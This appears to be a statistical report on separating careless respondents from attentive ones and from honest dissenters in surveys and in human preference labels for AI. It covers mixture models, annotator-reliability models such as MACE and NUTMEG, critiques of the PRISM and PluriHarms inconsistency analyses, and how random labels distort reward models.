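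No round can lower the likelihood, but the algorithm can stop at a local peak, so it is sensible to run it from several starting guesses. Free software, such as the R package depmixS4, does the calculation. Visser (2023), in *Dimensional Change Card Sort task*, uses it to fit two binomial groups to young children's scores on six trials of a sorting task.

### When the groups look alike

Now suppose the 20 questions have two options and attentive people get only 60% right. With c = 0.2 as before, a person with 12 correct answers is random with probability 0.14, close to the 0.2 we would assume without seeing the score. Each additional correct answer divides the odds by only 1.5. A person is more likely to be random than attentive only if they get 7 or fewer answers right, and only 13% of random respondents score that low.

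The model can estimate c even when it classifies individuals poorly, but it then needs a very large sample. With 200 people, the standard error of c is about 3 percentage points in the four-option example and about 14 points in the two-option one. A researcher who estimated c as 20% in the two-option study couldn't rule out 0% or 45%. Reducing that study's standard error to 3 points would take about 4,600 people.

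A short calculation shows where the information about c comes from. Score each answer y as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let a be the average of y − g, and let b be the average of (y₁ − g)(y₂ − g) over pairs of questions answered by the same person. Random respondents contribute zero to both averages, so:

a = (1 − c)(p − g)

b = (1 − c)(p − g)²

Dividing b by a gives p − g, and a²/b gives 1 − c. If each person answers only one question, there are no pairs of answers from which to calculate b, so many combinations of c and p fit the data equally well, and c and p are not identifiable. Two questions per person are enough in principle if g is known and all attentive people are equally good.

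That last assumption is rarely true. If everyone pays attention but people's accuracy varies with a standard deviation of σ, then b = a² + σ², and the calculation gives a false careless share:

false c = σ² / (a² + σ²)

In the two-option example, the average score is 58%, so a = 0.08. A standard deviation of 4 percentage points in ability would produce an estimate of 20% random respondents when there were none. In the four-option example, where the average is 69% and a = 0.44, the same error would take a standard deviation of 22 points. A standard deviation of 4 points is ordinary, so this simple model is nearly useless on a hard two-option task, however many people take part.

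### Weak and confused respondents

UBC-Stat-ML's *Mixtures*, a set of teaching notes, applies the same model to the scores of 30 students who answered 20 true/false questions. Some students scored around 50% and others much higher. The notes start with one student who got 9 right. They assume a prior probability of one third that the student was guessing and, if the student wasn't, treat every ability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The probability that the student was guessing is then about 0.6. According to the notes, though, the questions may just have been too difficult for the student.

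The model lets ability vary by drawing each attentive student's accuracy from a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose center and spread are estimated from the whole class. Random respondents then show up as an extra cluster at the chance level that doesn't fit the curve. This works only if attentive students' abilities form a single hump. If half the class had never studied the subject, there would be two humps even if every student was trying, and the model could label the lower one as guessing.

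Visser's model also estimates the accuracy of the low-scoring group, g, instead of fixing it at chance. If a group of participants gets 10% of two-option questions right, they have probably reversed the instructions, and the researcher may be able to recover their answers by flipping them. A model with g fixed at 50% would count these participants as random, because a score of 10% is more likely under random clicking than under careful reading.

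Someone who reads every question but doesn't know any of the answers will still score at chance, like a random clicker. When attentive people know some of the answers, a researcher can better separate them from random clickers by looking at which questions each person got right. Suppose attentive people get 70% of ten easy two-option questions right and 50% of ten hard ones. Two people each have 12 correct answers, so the simple model gives both a 14% probability of being random. One got 8 easy and 4 hard questions right, which lowers the probability to about 5%. The other got 4 easy and 8 hard questions right, which raises it to 58%. This method doesn't help when every question is too hard for the person.

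### Adding checks and response times

The model can use attention checks as evidence instead of as grounds for exclusion. Suppose a random respondent fails a four-option check 75% of the time and an attentive one fails it 5% of the time. A failure then multiplies the odds of being random by 0.75/0.05 = 15, and a pass multiplies them by 0.25/0.95, or about 0.26. For the person with 12 correct answers on the hard two-option test, the probability of being random rises from 14% to 71% after a failed check and falls to 4% after a passed one. One check is more informative here than a few extra questions, because attentive people almost always pass the check but find the questions hard.

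Multiplying the odds in this way assumes that checks and scores are unrelated within each group. That is wrong if, for example, attentive people with poor English do badly on both. The model would then overestimate the probability that they answered at random.

Response times can also help identify random responses. *Mixture models*, a textbook chapter on cognitive modeling, gives an example with simulated data in which 80% of responses are deliberate and typically take about 500 milliseconds, while the other 20% are lapses that take anywhere from 200 to 2,000 milliseconds. Under these assumptions, a response after 500 milliseconds has about a 3% probability of being a lapse, and one after a full second has a 97% probability. In an online study, however, a slow answer can also come from someone who is thinking or asking a chatbot.

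Test researchers more often worry about fast answers. Ulitzsch et al. describe models that mix solution behavior, in which ability and difficulty determine the answer, with rapid guessing. They also describe simpler rules, such as a cutoff at 10% of the average time for an item, or at the time where accuracy begins to exceed chance. The second rule is attractive because researchers can check in the data whether answers faster than the cutoff contain any information.

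Response time alone can misidentify random respondents. *Identifying Ability and Nonability Groups* applied a mixture model with response times to a language test on which people apparently either knew the rule or didn't, and those who didn't know it gained nothing from spending longer. Fast answers on such a test may be good ones. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), online participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation in 44.8% of cases, yet did about as well on the task as laboratory participants. A model for this kind of study should treat ignoring the explanation and answering at random as different behaviors.

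### Comparing the model with simpler ones

A two-group model will usually find a second group, so researchers should check whether the data need one. A common measure is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = −2 × ln(likelihood) + k × ln(number of people)

Here k is the number of values that the model estimates, and a lower BIC is better. For the ten invented people above, the BIC is 130.5 for a model in which everyone has the same accuracy, 124.2 for the two-group model, and about 127 for a one-group model in which ability follows a beta distribution. About half of the two-group model's improvement therefore comes from letting people differ at all. Beating the equal-accuracy model is very weak evidence for a random group, so the comparison should always include a one-group model with varying ability.

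The usual significance test for comparing nested models doesn't work here, because c = 0 lies at the edge of the possible range and p has a different role there. A safe alternative is to simulate many datasets from the one-group model, fit both models to each, and count how often the two-group model's advantage in fit is at least as large as in the real data.

BIC can also select a model with a random group when no such group exists. *Mixture Item Response Models for Inattentive Responding Behavior* reports simulations in which nobody was inattentive. With 10 items, BIC selected a model with a random group in 6 of 20 datasets of 500 people and in 13 of 20 datasets of 2,000. With 20 items, it did so in only 2 of 20 datasets at either sample size. These errors had little effect because the estimated share of random respondents was tiny. It is therefore better to report the estimate of c with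 its uncertainty than to report only which model was selected.

### Rating scales

Ratings have no right answers, so a mixture model needs some other pattern that attentive people follow and careless people don't. In questionnaires, this pattern is usually the relationship between answers to different items. For example, attentive people who agree that they enjoy parties tend to agree that they like meeting strangers and disagree that they prefer to be alone.

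Item response models describe this pattern. In the one that *Mixture Item Response Models for Inattentive Responding Behavior* uses, each person has a trait level θ, such as satisfaction with a service. For neighboring points on the rating scale, j − 1 and j:

ln(probability of j / probability of j − 1) = α(θ − β)

Each item has its own slope α, which determines how strongly the trait affects the answer, and each step on the scale has its own threshold β. For random respondents, the model sets α and every β to zero, so the trait has no effect and each of the five points on the scale has a probability of 20%. A third group picks the midpoint 90% of the time.

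In one set of simulations, 2,000 people answered 10 items, 16% of them at random and 4% mostly at the midpoint. The model correctly classified about 95% of the random respondents and more than 99% of the attentive ones, even though the simulated traits didn't follow the bell curve that the model assumes. But the random answers were generated exactly as the model assumes, so the model will probably be less accurate on real data. Applied to 6,183 people's ratings of Australian train services on 25 items, the model put 6% in the random group and 2% in the midpoint group.

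An older approach fits a single-group model and flags people whose answers are improbable under that model. The best-known flag, l_z, takes the log-likelihood of a person's answers, subtracts the value expected for someone with that trait level, and divides by the standard deviation. In the simulations, l_z caught 73% of random respondents on average but only 14% of those who stuck to the midpoint. Because the model is fitted to everyone's answers, careless people distort it, which makes the test far too conservative. The test should have flagged 5% of attentive people, but in the simulations with 2,000 people and 10 items, it flagged about 1% of them when 10% of respondents were inattentive and less than 0.1% when 30% were.

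*SURVEYMAN* (Tosch and Berger, 2014) proposes flagging respondents using entropy, a measure of unpredictability. For each of a person's answers, it takes the share q of respondents who chose the same option, calculates q × log₂(q), and sums the results. It flags people whose total lies outside a 95% interval. In three runs of a language survey on Mechanical Turk, this flagged about 6%, 6% and 15% of respondents. An interval that covers 95% of scores would flag around 5% of any sample, so the two lower figures may mean very little. The 15% is more convincing because many of those people had clicked repeatedly on the same position.

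The formula can also make a very unusual answer look more ordinary than a popular one, because an option that 1% of people choose adds −0.07 to the total, while one that 90% choose adds −0.14. Summing log₂(q) instead of q·log₂(q) would avoid this.

The beta mixture model that estimated a careless share of 8% in one questionnaire is designed for slider ratings. It describes each attentive person's ratings with a beta distribution that depends on their traits and on the item, and uses a single beta distribution for all careless people. In simulated samples of 300 people with 10 items, the model overestimated the careless share when careless people stayed near one end of the slider. It estimated 7.5% when the true share was 5%, and 18.6% when it was 15%.

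Identifying individuals was harder. When 5% of people were careless, flagging everyone whose estimated probability of being careless was above 0.5 missed nearly half of the careless people under two of the three patterns tested. Ranking everyone by that probability and flagging as many people as the estimated share implied missed fewer than 10%. The 8% estimate came from the slider answers of 851 people, who then answered the same questions on five-point scales. The estimate from the five-point scales was 4.7%, and the two lists of careless people overlapped only modestly. Carelessness may depend on the format, or the models may often pick the wrong people.

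### When the form of carelessness is unknown

All these models require the researcher to specify how careless people answer. Kim's 2026 method, ExHuber, avoids this by averaging over every possible distribution of careless answers, giving more weight to those concentrated on a few scores. In simulations with 500 people and 10 items, it accurately estimated the average for attentive people when up to 40% of people gave the same answer throughout or repeated a sequence such as 1-2-3-4-5. People who answer in these ways are easy to recognize because their total scores fall on only a few values.

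All the methods Kim tested made errors when careless people's scores overlapped with everyone else's, as they do with random clicking. A mixture item response model did better than ExHuber when at least 20% of people were careless, because it uses the answers to individual items and not just the total score.

Another of Kim's simulations shows the same identifiability problem as the two-option test. Attentive people endorsed an average of 30% of the 20 items. When careless people endorsed 75%, ExHuber's intervals were reliable as long as no more than 30% of the sample was careless. But every method that used all the responses was biased toward the careless people when they endorsed 45%, and no ExHuber settings fixed this.

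Kim also analyzed a personality questionnaire completed by 394 people, 136 of whom failed at least one of two attention checks. On a scale from 0 to 1, average conscientiousness was 0.710 among those who passed both checks and about 0.668 in the whole sample. ExHuber estimated 0.701 and the mixture item response model 0.702. On the other four scales, ExHuber's estimate stayed close to the uncorrected one, while the mixture model's was closer to the average of those who passed. ExHuber's estimate of the careless share ranged from 8% to 28% across the scales, whereas 35% of people had failed a check. Kim therefore interprets ExHuber's figure as the share of answers that depart from the attentive model, not the share of careless people.

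The design of the questionnaire may matter more than the choice of detection method. In *Learning to Pay Attention*, Triantafyllopoulos and Ipeirotis (2026) tested several ways of detecting inattention on nine survey datasets that still included the people who had failed checks. Even simple linear models did well when the survey contained groups of overlapping items, and complicated models added little. Many AI evaluations lack such items because participants give one overall rating to each of a handful of unrelated replies. Adding a few questions that ask about the same quality in different words would make careless ratings much easier to find.

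### Attention that fades

A person who starts well and then stops reading belongs to both groups. With known answers, the binomial model can allow for this by considering every point at which the person might have stopped. The probability of a correct answer is p before that point and g after it. Suppose a person gets 8 of the first 10 four-option questions right and 2 of the last 10, when attentive people get 80%. The simple model uses only the total, 10 correct answers out of 20, and gives a 55% probability of guessing. But a switch to guessing after question 10 makes this sequence about 780 times as probable as guessing throughout does, and about 3,800 times as probable as attention throughout does. The model has to spread its prior probability among many possible switching points, but the evidence here is strong enough to outweigh that.

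*When Respondents Don't Care Anymore* (Welz and Alfons, 2023) presents CODERS, a method for long questionnaires without right answers that doesn't use a mixture model. It trains a neural network to compress everyone's answers and reconstruct them, which works well for answers that follow the usual relationships between items and badly for random ones. It also measures how long each person repeats a pattern. It then tests statistically for an item at which the reconstruction errors or the repetition change abruptly.

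Welz and Alfons simulated 500 people answering 300 items, with a quarter of the careless people following each of four patterns. At the strictness levels they tried, CODERS missed 18% to 26% of the people who became careless, and it located the change to within two or three items on average. It rarely flagged attentive people. It found nearly everyone who repeated answers but missed more than half of those who clicked at random. When carelessness began in the first half of the questionnaire, it missed about 75% of random clickers even at its least strict setting. With only 60 items, about as many as the 63 choices in the task-allocation study, it caught very few of them. It also failed to detect people who became careless for a while and then paid attention again.

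On real data from 20,993 people who had taken a 300-item personality test, CODERS flagged between 181 and 856 people, depending on how strictly it was set. The change came near item 145 on average. Welz and Alfons suggest keeping the answers before the change and treating the later ones as missing data. This keeps about half of a typical flagged person's answers, whereas deleting the person would lose them all. The researcher still has to handle the missing answers properly, since people who lose interest may differ from those who don't.

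### Why deleting people at a cutoff works badly

If a researcher deletes everyone whose estimated probability of being random is above 0.5 and analyzes the rest as usual, a person with a probability of 0.45 is treated as certainly attentive and one with 0.55 as certainly random. If the groups overlap, the researcher keeps many random respondents and deletes many attentive ones.

Sawtooth Software's *False Positives in the Test for Identifying Random Respondents* (2020) measured how often a cutoff meant to remove random respondents also removes genuine ones. The company simulated genuine respondents, with realistic preferences and some error, who chose the best and worst of five items at a time. A cutoff that caught 95% of random respondents also rejected about 8% of the genuine ones when each person answered 23 questions, and 19% when each answered 8. In a sample of 400 genuine and 100 random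 respondents, the 8-question version would remove 95 random respondents and 76 genuine ones.

Deleting low scorers from an experiment can distort the result more than keeping everyone. Suppose a control group and a group given explanations each answer 10 four-option questions. A fifth of each group guesses, and attentive people get 50% right without an explanation and 60% with one. Keeping everyone gives a difference of 8 percentage points instead of the true 10. Someone who guesses gets 2.5 right on average, so a researcher might delete everyone with 3 or fewer. This removes 78% of the guessers, but also 17% of the attentive people in the control group and 5% of those in the explanation group. The remaining people average 54.3% in the control group and 60.9% in the explanation group, a difference of 6.6 points. The difference shrinks because the deletion removes more low-scoring attentive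 people from the control group, which inflates its average. Deleting only those with 2 or fewer gives 7.8 points, which is still no better than keeping everyone.

It is better to estimate the effect inside the model by fitting both groups together, with one value of p for people who saw the explanation, another for those who didn't, and a careless share that may differ between the groups. The EM algorithm weights each person by their probability of being attentive, as in the ten-person example. If the assumptions hold, the estimated difference approaches the true 10 points as the sample grows. The standard error also reflects the uncertainty about who was random, unlike the standard error from an analysis after deletion.

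Weighting is less effective if the outcome was not part of the model. Suppose attentive people give a chatbot an average rating of 70 and random respondents 50. A test splits the sample into two equal halves, whose members have a 40% and a 60% probability of being random. The halves' average ratings are 62 and 58. Weighting each half by its probability of being attentive gives 60.4, barely better than the unweighted 60, because the random respondents still count. Deleting the worse half gives 62. Ratings fall by 4 points as the probability of being random rises by 20 percentage points, so extending the line to a probability of zero gives the correct average of 70. A model that includes the ratings does this calculation automatically, and it also works when each person has a different probability. It still assumes that ratings are unrelated to test scores among attentive people and among random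 respondents.

### Use in studies of AI

No preprint on arXiv seems to have reanalyzed a human evaluation of AI with a mixture model. Studies usually exclude people by fixed rules. Loconte and colleagues, for example, went from 493 participants to 373 in this way. The people they excluded included 66 who had misplaced the sliders in the attention check, or 13.4% of the original sample. Someone who placed the sliders at random would almost never pass that check, so about 13% of participants were careless if attentive people never failed it, and about 9% if attentive people failed it 5% of the time. A mixture model could combine this check with the participants' other answers and keep all 493 in the analysis, if the data include the people who failed.

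The main practical obstacle is the lack of suitable data. Triantafyllopoulos and Ipeirotis found few suitable datasets because most researchers release only the cleaned version. A reanalysis also needs each person's answer to each question, since group averages don't show how a person's answers to different questions are related. Explanation studies are the most promising because they often have known answers and many questions per person. Preference labels usually have no known answers, so they require models that estimate the answers and the annotators' reliability together.

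The two-group model also can't detect people who let a good chatbot answer for them, because they will look attentive. A third group with nearly perfect accuracy could include them, but it would include real experts too. Telling the two apart would take evidence other than the scores, such as typing records.

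## Preference labels and the difference between carelessness and disagreement

When people choose the better of two chatbot answers, there is usually no answer key, so researchers often judge the quality of preference labels by how much annotators agree. But a researcher can see only that two annotators chose differently, not whether one was careless or both chose the answer they preferred.

### What low agreement can mean

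Suppose two annotators judge the same pairs of answers and agree 80% of the time when both are paying attention. Now suppose that each of their labels is random with probability 0.2. Both annotators are attentive on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the pairs. On the other 36%, at least one of them is guessing, so they agree half the time. The observed agreement is 0.64 × 80% + 0.36 × 50% = 69.2%. If a is the agreement between attentive annotators and c is the share of random labels, the formula for two options is:

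observed agreement − 1/2 = (1 − c)² × (a − 1/2)

Random labels lower agreement between two people more than they lower a test score, because a comparison of two labels is uninformative if either one is random. If 20% of labels are random, a test score loses 20% of its distance from chance, while agreement loses 36%.

Honest disagreement can produce the same 69.2%. If everyone pays attention and a share q of people prefer the more popular answer in each pair, two annotators agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². This is 80% when q is 88.7% and 69.2% when q is 81%. Raising the share of people who prefer the less popular answer from about 11% to 19% therefore lowers agreement as much as making a fifth of the labels random.

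Carelessness and disagreement can produce the same vote totals. If 88.7% of attentive people prefer an answer and a fifth of the labels are random, the answer gets 0.8 × 88.7% + 0.2 × 50% = 81% of the votes. It would also get 81% if everyone were attentive and 81% preferred it, so nobody could tell from the totals which explanation was right. Measures such as Cohen's kappa, which rescales agreement so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, have the same problem because they use the same votes.

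Easy items can help distinguish carelessness from disagreement. In Hakimi and colleagues' study of German TikTok comments, pairs of annotators agreed on more than 90% of comments about clear-cut topics but on only 56% to 69% of those about contested topics. Even if all the disagreement about clear-cut topics came from random labels, at most 11% of the labels would be random. Random labels at that rate would lower 74% agreement to 69%, so they can explain only a small part of the disagreement about contested topics. This reasoning assumes that people are equally careless on easy and hard comments. This check could also miss someone who always answered "no", since that person would agree with everyone else about clearly harmless comments.

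When annotators are meant to represent the public, as in one of the roles that Coyne describes, researchers shouldn't expect high agreement at all.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a model that estimates the true labels and each annotator's reliability together. It assumes that every item has one true label, which the researcher can't see. Each annotator has their own probability of giving each possible label when a particular label is true. The model also assumes that, given an item's true label, annotators make mistakes independently of one another.

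Annotators' accuracy can be measured without knowing any correct answers, from how often pairs of them agree. In a simplified version with two labels, each annotator has a single accuracy p. Let e = 2p − 1, so that e is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. Two annotators then agree with probability (1 + e₁e₂)/2.

In an invented example, Ana agrees with Ben and with Cleo 58% of the time each, while Ben and Cleo agree 52% of the time. Doubling each figure and subtracting 1 gives the product of each pair's e values, which are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. Ana's e squared is therefore 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, so her e is 0.8 and her accuracy is 90%. Ben and Cleo each have an e of 0.2 and an accuracy of 60%. The calculation requires at least three annotators and assumes they do better than chance.

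With these accuracies, the model's label can differ from the majority's. If the two labels are equally likely beforehand and Ana disagrees with both of the others, her answer multiplies the odds in favor of her label by 9, and each of theirs divides them by 1.5. The odds are then 9/(1.5 × 1.5) = 4 to 1 that Ana is right. With real data, researchers usually fit the model with the EM algorithm, starting from majority votes.

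Hovy and colleagues' MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation, 2013) models careless responding more directly. It assumes that an annotator pays attention to each item with probability θ and then gives the true label. Otherwise the annotator "spams", drawing a label from a personal distribution, ζ, regardless of the item. ζ is uniform for someone who clicks at random and puts all its probability on "no" for someone who always answers "no" when spamming. The model estimates ζ and θ, which Hovy and colleagues call competence, for each annotator. In this report's terms, 1 − θ is the careless share of that person's labels.

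MACE assumes that attentive people are always right. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an intentional simplification that keeps the focus on spamming. As a result, the model also counts honest mistakes and misunderstandings as spam.

### How careful dissenters come to look like spammers

Both models assume that each item has a single true label, which is a serious problem when people have different values. Suppose 80% of annotators share one set of values and 20% share another. Everyone pays attention, and the two groups agree on 70% of the items but give opposite answers on the other 30%. The models will usually treat the majority's answers as true, so the minority will seem to be right 70% of the time. MACE can fit this pattern by giving the minority a competence of about 0.4, meaning that they gave the true label on 40% of items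 and tossed a coin on the other 60%. Careful people would then appear to have been careless most of the time. If the researcher removed the minority, agreement would rise to 100%, which would look like an improvement in quality.

In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated this situation with 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority, and 500 items with five labels each. Dawid and Skene's model, MACE, majority voting and two other methods all recovered the majority's true opinions well, but they became less accurate about the minority's as the groups disagreed on more items. Their own model, also called NUTMEG, is close to MACE but allows each group its own true label for each item. Its estimates of the annotators' competence correlated at 0.81 with their true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

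NUTMEG requires each annotator's group as an input. The simulated groups matched the disagreements perfectly, but real groups may not. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people how harmful it would be for a chatbot to comply with various requests. Demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in their ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis allowed the traits to interact. Much of the variation came from the requests, but these figures still suggest that sorting people by age or politics would put many honest dissenters in the wrong group.

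Fleisig and colleagues tested reliability scores on real data. They needed datasets that still included answers from people the original researchers had identified as spammers, and found only 2 among the 22 they considered. One had safety ratings of 350 items from 123 people, including 19 spammers. The other had answers from 207 Mechanical Turk workers, including 40 spammers, to 16 questions about their experiences of crowdwork. Fleisig and colleagues ranked everyone by MACE competence, by average agreement with the others, and by a score called CrowdTruth, then removed people starting with the lowest-ranked.

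Removing people makes the overall classification more accurate only if more than half of those removed are spammers. On the Mechanical Turk survey, no method met this condition at any cutoff. On the safety ratings, MACE and average agreement met it when they removed fewer than 10% of annotators, and they did best at 2% to 4%. But removing 4% of the 123 annotators removes only about 5 people, so at least 14 of the 19 spammers remain in the data. Removing more than about 5% moved the average label further from that of the genuine annotators.

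Most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's. Those who stood out varied their answers less than genuine annotators did, often giving nearly the same answer every time. Someone who always chooses the most common label will agree with other people fairly often, and more often than a thoughtful dissenter will. The original researchers identified the spammers with several quality checks, which may have misjudged some people, but these results are still a good reason not to exclude anyone for low agreement alone.

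### What repeated items add

Repeating an item shows whether annotators agree with themselves. A careful dissenter will usually give the same unpopular answer twice, while someone who clicks at random will match their first answer half the time. Repeated items can therefore distinguish the two explanations for 69.2% agreement, which predict the same votes when each item is shown once. Annotators would repeat their answers 100% of the time if everyone had a firm opinion and paid attention, but 82% of the time if a fifth of the labels were random.

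Repeating questions can also help tell individual careless respondents from dissenters. If ten two-option questions are repeated, someone who clicks at random has about a 1% chance of giving the same answer both times on at least nine of them, while a dissenter who repeats their answer 95% of the time has a 91% chance.

When a pair appears again, the two responses should switch sides. Someone who always clicks left would otherwise seem perfectly consistent, but after the switch they contradict their earlier choice every time. People who let a chatbot answer for them may still pass this check.

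It helps to repeat some pairs that have an obvious favorite and some that are contested. Annotators who contradict themselves on the obvious pairs are probably careless, but those who do so only on the contested pairs may just find them hard to decide.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, so that each person sees at least 15 to 20 repeats. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 labels at $0.50 each adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. Even 20 repeats measure one person's consistency only roughly. Someone who gives the same label 80% of the time in the long run could easily do so on anywhere from 60% to 95% of those 20 repeats.

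### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many preference labels don't reflect a genuine preference. Their evidence is that some people in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, rated the same or similar content differently. They counted ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale.

In one analysis of PRISM, there were 683 pairs in which the same person had rated very similar content, and 136 of these pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent. A robustness check in the same paper used the same similarity threshold but included 43,933 pairs, of which 54.9% were inconsistent. The larger count may include different models' replies to one prompt, which people could reasonably rate differently. Even among the 136 inconsistent pairs, only 65 had identical replies. It is therefore hard to say how inconsistent PRISM's participants were.

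The researchers looked more closely at 44 inconsistent pairs in which the prompt, reply and model were all identical. They sorted these into four categories:

| Category | Pairs | Example | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no real preference to report | 25 (57%) | A correct explanation of the rules of geocaching | 89 and 15 |
| Constructed preference: an opinion formed on the spot | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
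| Measurement artifact: confusion or not reading | 4 (9%) | A reply that repeated the user's question | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement | 63 and 85 |

These percentages describe only inconsistent pairs, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. The researchers also relied heavily on content when they chose a category. They classified all 18 inconsistent pairs about greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they could see no reason to prefer one rating to another. A careless click would count as a non-attitude on a greeting but as a constructed preference on the reply about Kanye West, so the categories can't show how much of the inconsistency came from inattention.

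PRISM's design may explain some of the differences. After the first turn of a conversation, Kirk and colleagues showed participants two replies from the same model. On a simple prompt such as "Hello", the model could have produced the same reply twice, and a participant who saw both at once may have moved the sliders apart because they thought one reply had to score higher. Four of the nine examples in Ghafouri and colleagues' paper also include a rating of exactly 50, possibly because participants left a slider in the middle.

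### Is inattention the main cause?

PluriHarms allows a better test because everyone rated the same 150 requests, in random order, from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). Li and colleagues recruited 108 people from Prolific and excluded 8 who failed at least one of three attention checks. Each check told participants to give a rating within a certain range, such as 40 to 60. A person who clicked at random would pass all three about 1% of the time.

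Ghafouri and colleagues respond to the concern about inattention by saying that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and rate unambiguous items consistently. Everyone in the PluriHarms data passed the checks, because those who failed had already been removed. But passing the checks doesn't rule out occasional lapses. Someone who rated a random fifth of the requests without reading them would still have about a 60% chance of passing all three. The paper reports no separate analysis of people who were consistent on unambiguous items.

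Comparing individual requests gives better evidence. The researchers found three pairs of differently worded requests that they considered equivalent. On a harmless pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, 5% of people gave the two requests ratings more than 30 points apart. The share was 22% for a pair about finding security flaws in software and 24% for a pair about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

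Suppose a careless rating is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. The average rating on the Goldman Sachs pair was about 6, so a careless rating would usually be more than 30 points from an attentive one. If careless ratings caused all of the large differences on this pair, they made up about 4% of its ratings. The same rate would produce large differences for only about 3% to 4% of people on the other two pairs. Random carelessness therefore seems to explain a small part of the inconsistency, unless people were much more careless with technical requests, which they may have been because difficult questions encourage shortcuts.

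Some of these people may also have disagreed with the researchers about which requests were equivalent. The two reactor requests had average ratings of 80 and 65, so participants as a group thought one was worse. One researcher judged equivalence, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that others could disagree.

Their reply is probably right for PluriHarms, where few careless respondents remained when the analysis began. It is still unclear whether it is right for PRISM.

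### Does inconsistency change the conclusions?

Ghafouri and colleagues also split PluriHarms participants at the median of an "inconsistency ratio". The more consistent half rated harm 13.2 points higher on average. They concluded that inconsistency is skewed toward tolerating harmful requests and is not just symmetrical noise.

The ratio measures how much a person's ratings vary among requests on one theme, such as self-harm, divided by the variation among random sets of the same person's ratings. A person who rates every request about self-harm 90 and every request about workplace conduct 10 has a ratio of 0. Another person who rates the mild requests on each theme 10 and the serious ones 90 has a ratio of about 1, the same as someone who clicks at random. But the requests on a theme aren't repeated or equivalent items. Li and colleagues deliberately chose requests of varying severity,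 so the second person may have read them more carefully than the first.

Judging by topic could explain the 13-point difference without any careless answers. People who judge this way give high ratings even to mild requests about alarming subjects, which raises their average and lowers their ratio. Inattention is a less likely explanation, because if attentive people averaged 70 and careless people 50, the share of careless people in the two halves would have to differ by about 66 percentage points to produce this difference.

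The paper claims that filtering out inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests. The researchers repeatedly drew five people at random and counted a rating above 50 as a vote for "harmful". Compared with samples from all annotators, samples from the more consistent half gave a different verdict on 17 requests, and samples from the less consistent half on 11. Seventeen out of 150 requests is 11.3%, not 18.6%. Adding the 11 gives 18.7%, so the published figure may combine the two comparisons, or it may refer to fewer than 150 requests.

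Removing any half of the annotators would flip some labels. The paper doesn't report how many change when a random half is removed, which would be the natural comparison. PluriHarms also contains unusually many borderline requests, where a few votes can change the label. An ordinary dataset with more clear-cut cases would probably have fewer flips.

Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings. They say it is an open question whether filtering or weighting would improve one.

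### What dataset builders do

When Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained an early chatbot on human preferences in 2022, they did little filtering of annotators by agreement. This kept honest dissenters in the data, along with any careless annotators.

Builders of newer datasets have used more direct checks. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons by annotators in five countries. The team used attention tests and removed more than 350 annotators. Using attention tests should be fairer to dissenters than removing people for low agreement, because passing a test doesn't depend on a person's opinions.

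Two other features of the dataset could help researchers separate carelessness from disagreement. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of responses, so researchers can see which sets divide people and which have a clear favorite. Annotators also explained 44% of their choices in writing. A relevant explanation for an unpopular choice suggests that the annotator really held that opinion, unless the explanation was written by a chatbot.

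Even attentive people may choose arbitrarily when the responses they compare hardly differ, and their labels will then look careless. Zhang and colleagues found that 21 language models tended to express similar values in their answers, even though people's preferences varied widely. To capture a wider range of preferences, the researchers asked a single model to write four responses with diverse values. At least one response reflected traditional values in 60% of these sets, compared with 15% when models produced each response independently. This method should also give annotators a more meaningful choice.

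Many items get only one label. Hakimi and colleagues paid for one label on each of 3,800 training comments and reserved multiple labels for the 1,200 evaluation comments. This is a sensible use of a limited budget, but nobody can calculate agreement on the training labels.

### How label noise reaches a reward model

A typical reward model gives each response a score, r, and predicts people's choices with the Bradley–Terry formula:

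probability of preferring response 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If attentive people prefer the first response 90% of the time, the two responses' scores should differ by 2.20. If a fifth of the labels are random, the observed preference falls to 82%, and the model learns a difference of 1.52. With enough data, it will still rank the two responses correctly. The main drawback is that training needs more labels.

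As with Elo ratings, though, random labels shrink large differences more than small ones. Suppose attentive people prefer a good response to a mediocre one 90% of the time and to a dangerous one 99% of the time. The dangerous response should score 4.60 points below the good one, about 2.1 times as far below it as the mediocre response. If a fifth of the labels are random, it scores only 2.11 points below, or 1.4 times as far. A developer who trains a chatbot with this reward model will therefore penalize dangerous answers too little relative to mediocre ones, however many labels they collect. If they knew the random share, they could correct for this by including it in the formula.

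Other careless habits can teach the reward model a false preference. Suppose attentive people don't care about length, but a fifth of the labels come from people who pick the longer answer without reading either. Longer answers will win 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 100% = 60% of comparisons, and the reward model will give them a bonus of about 0.4 points. More data will only make the estimate of this bonus more precise, and randomizing the order of the responses won't remove it. A chatbot trained with this reward model will learn to write longer answers. PRISM instructed its models to keep replies to 50 words or fewer, partly to prevent length from influencing the ratings.

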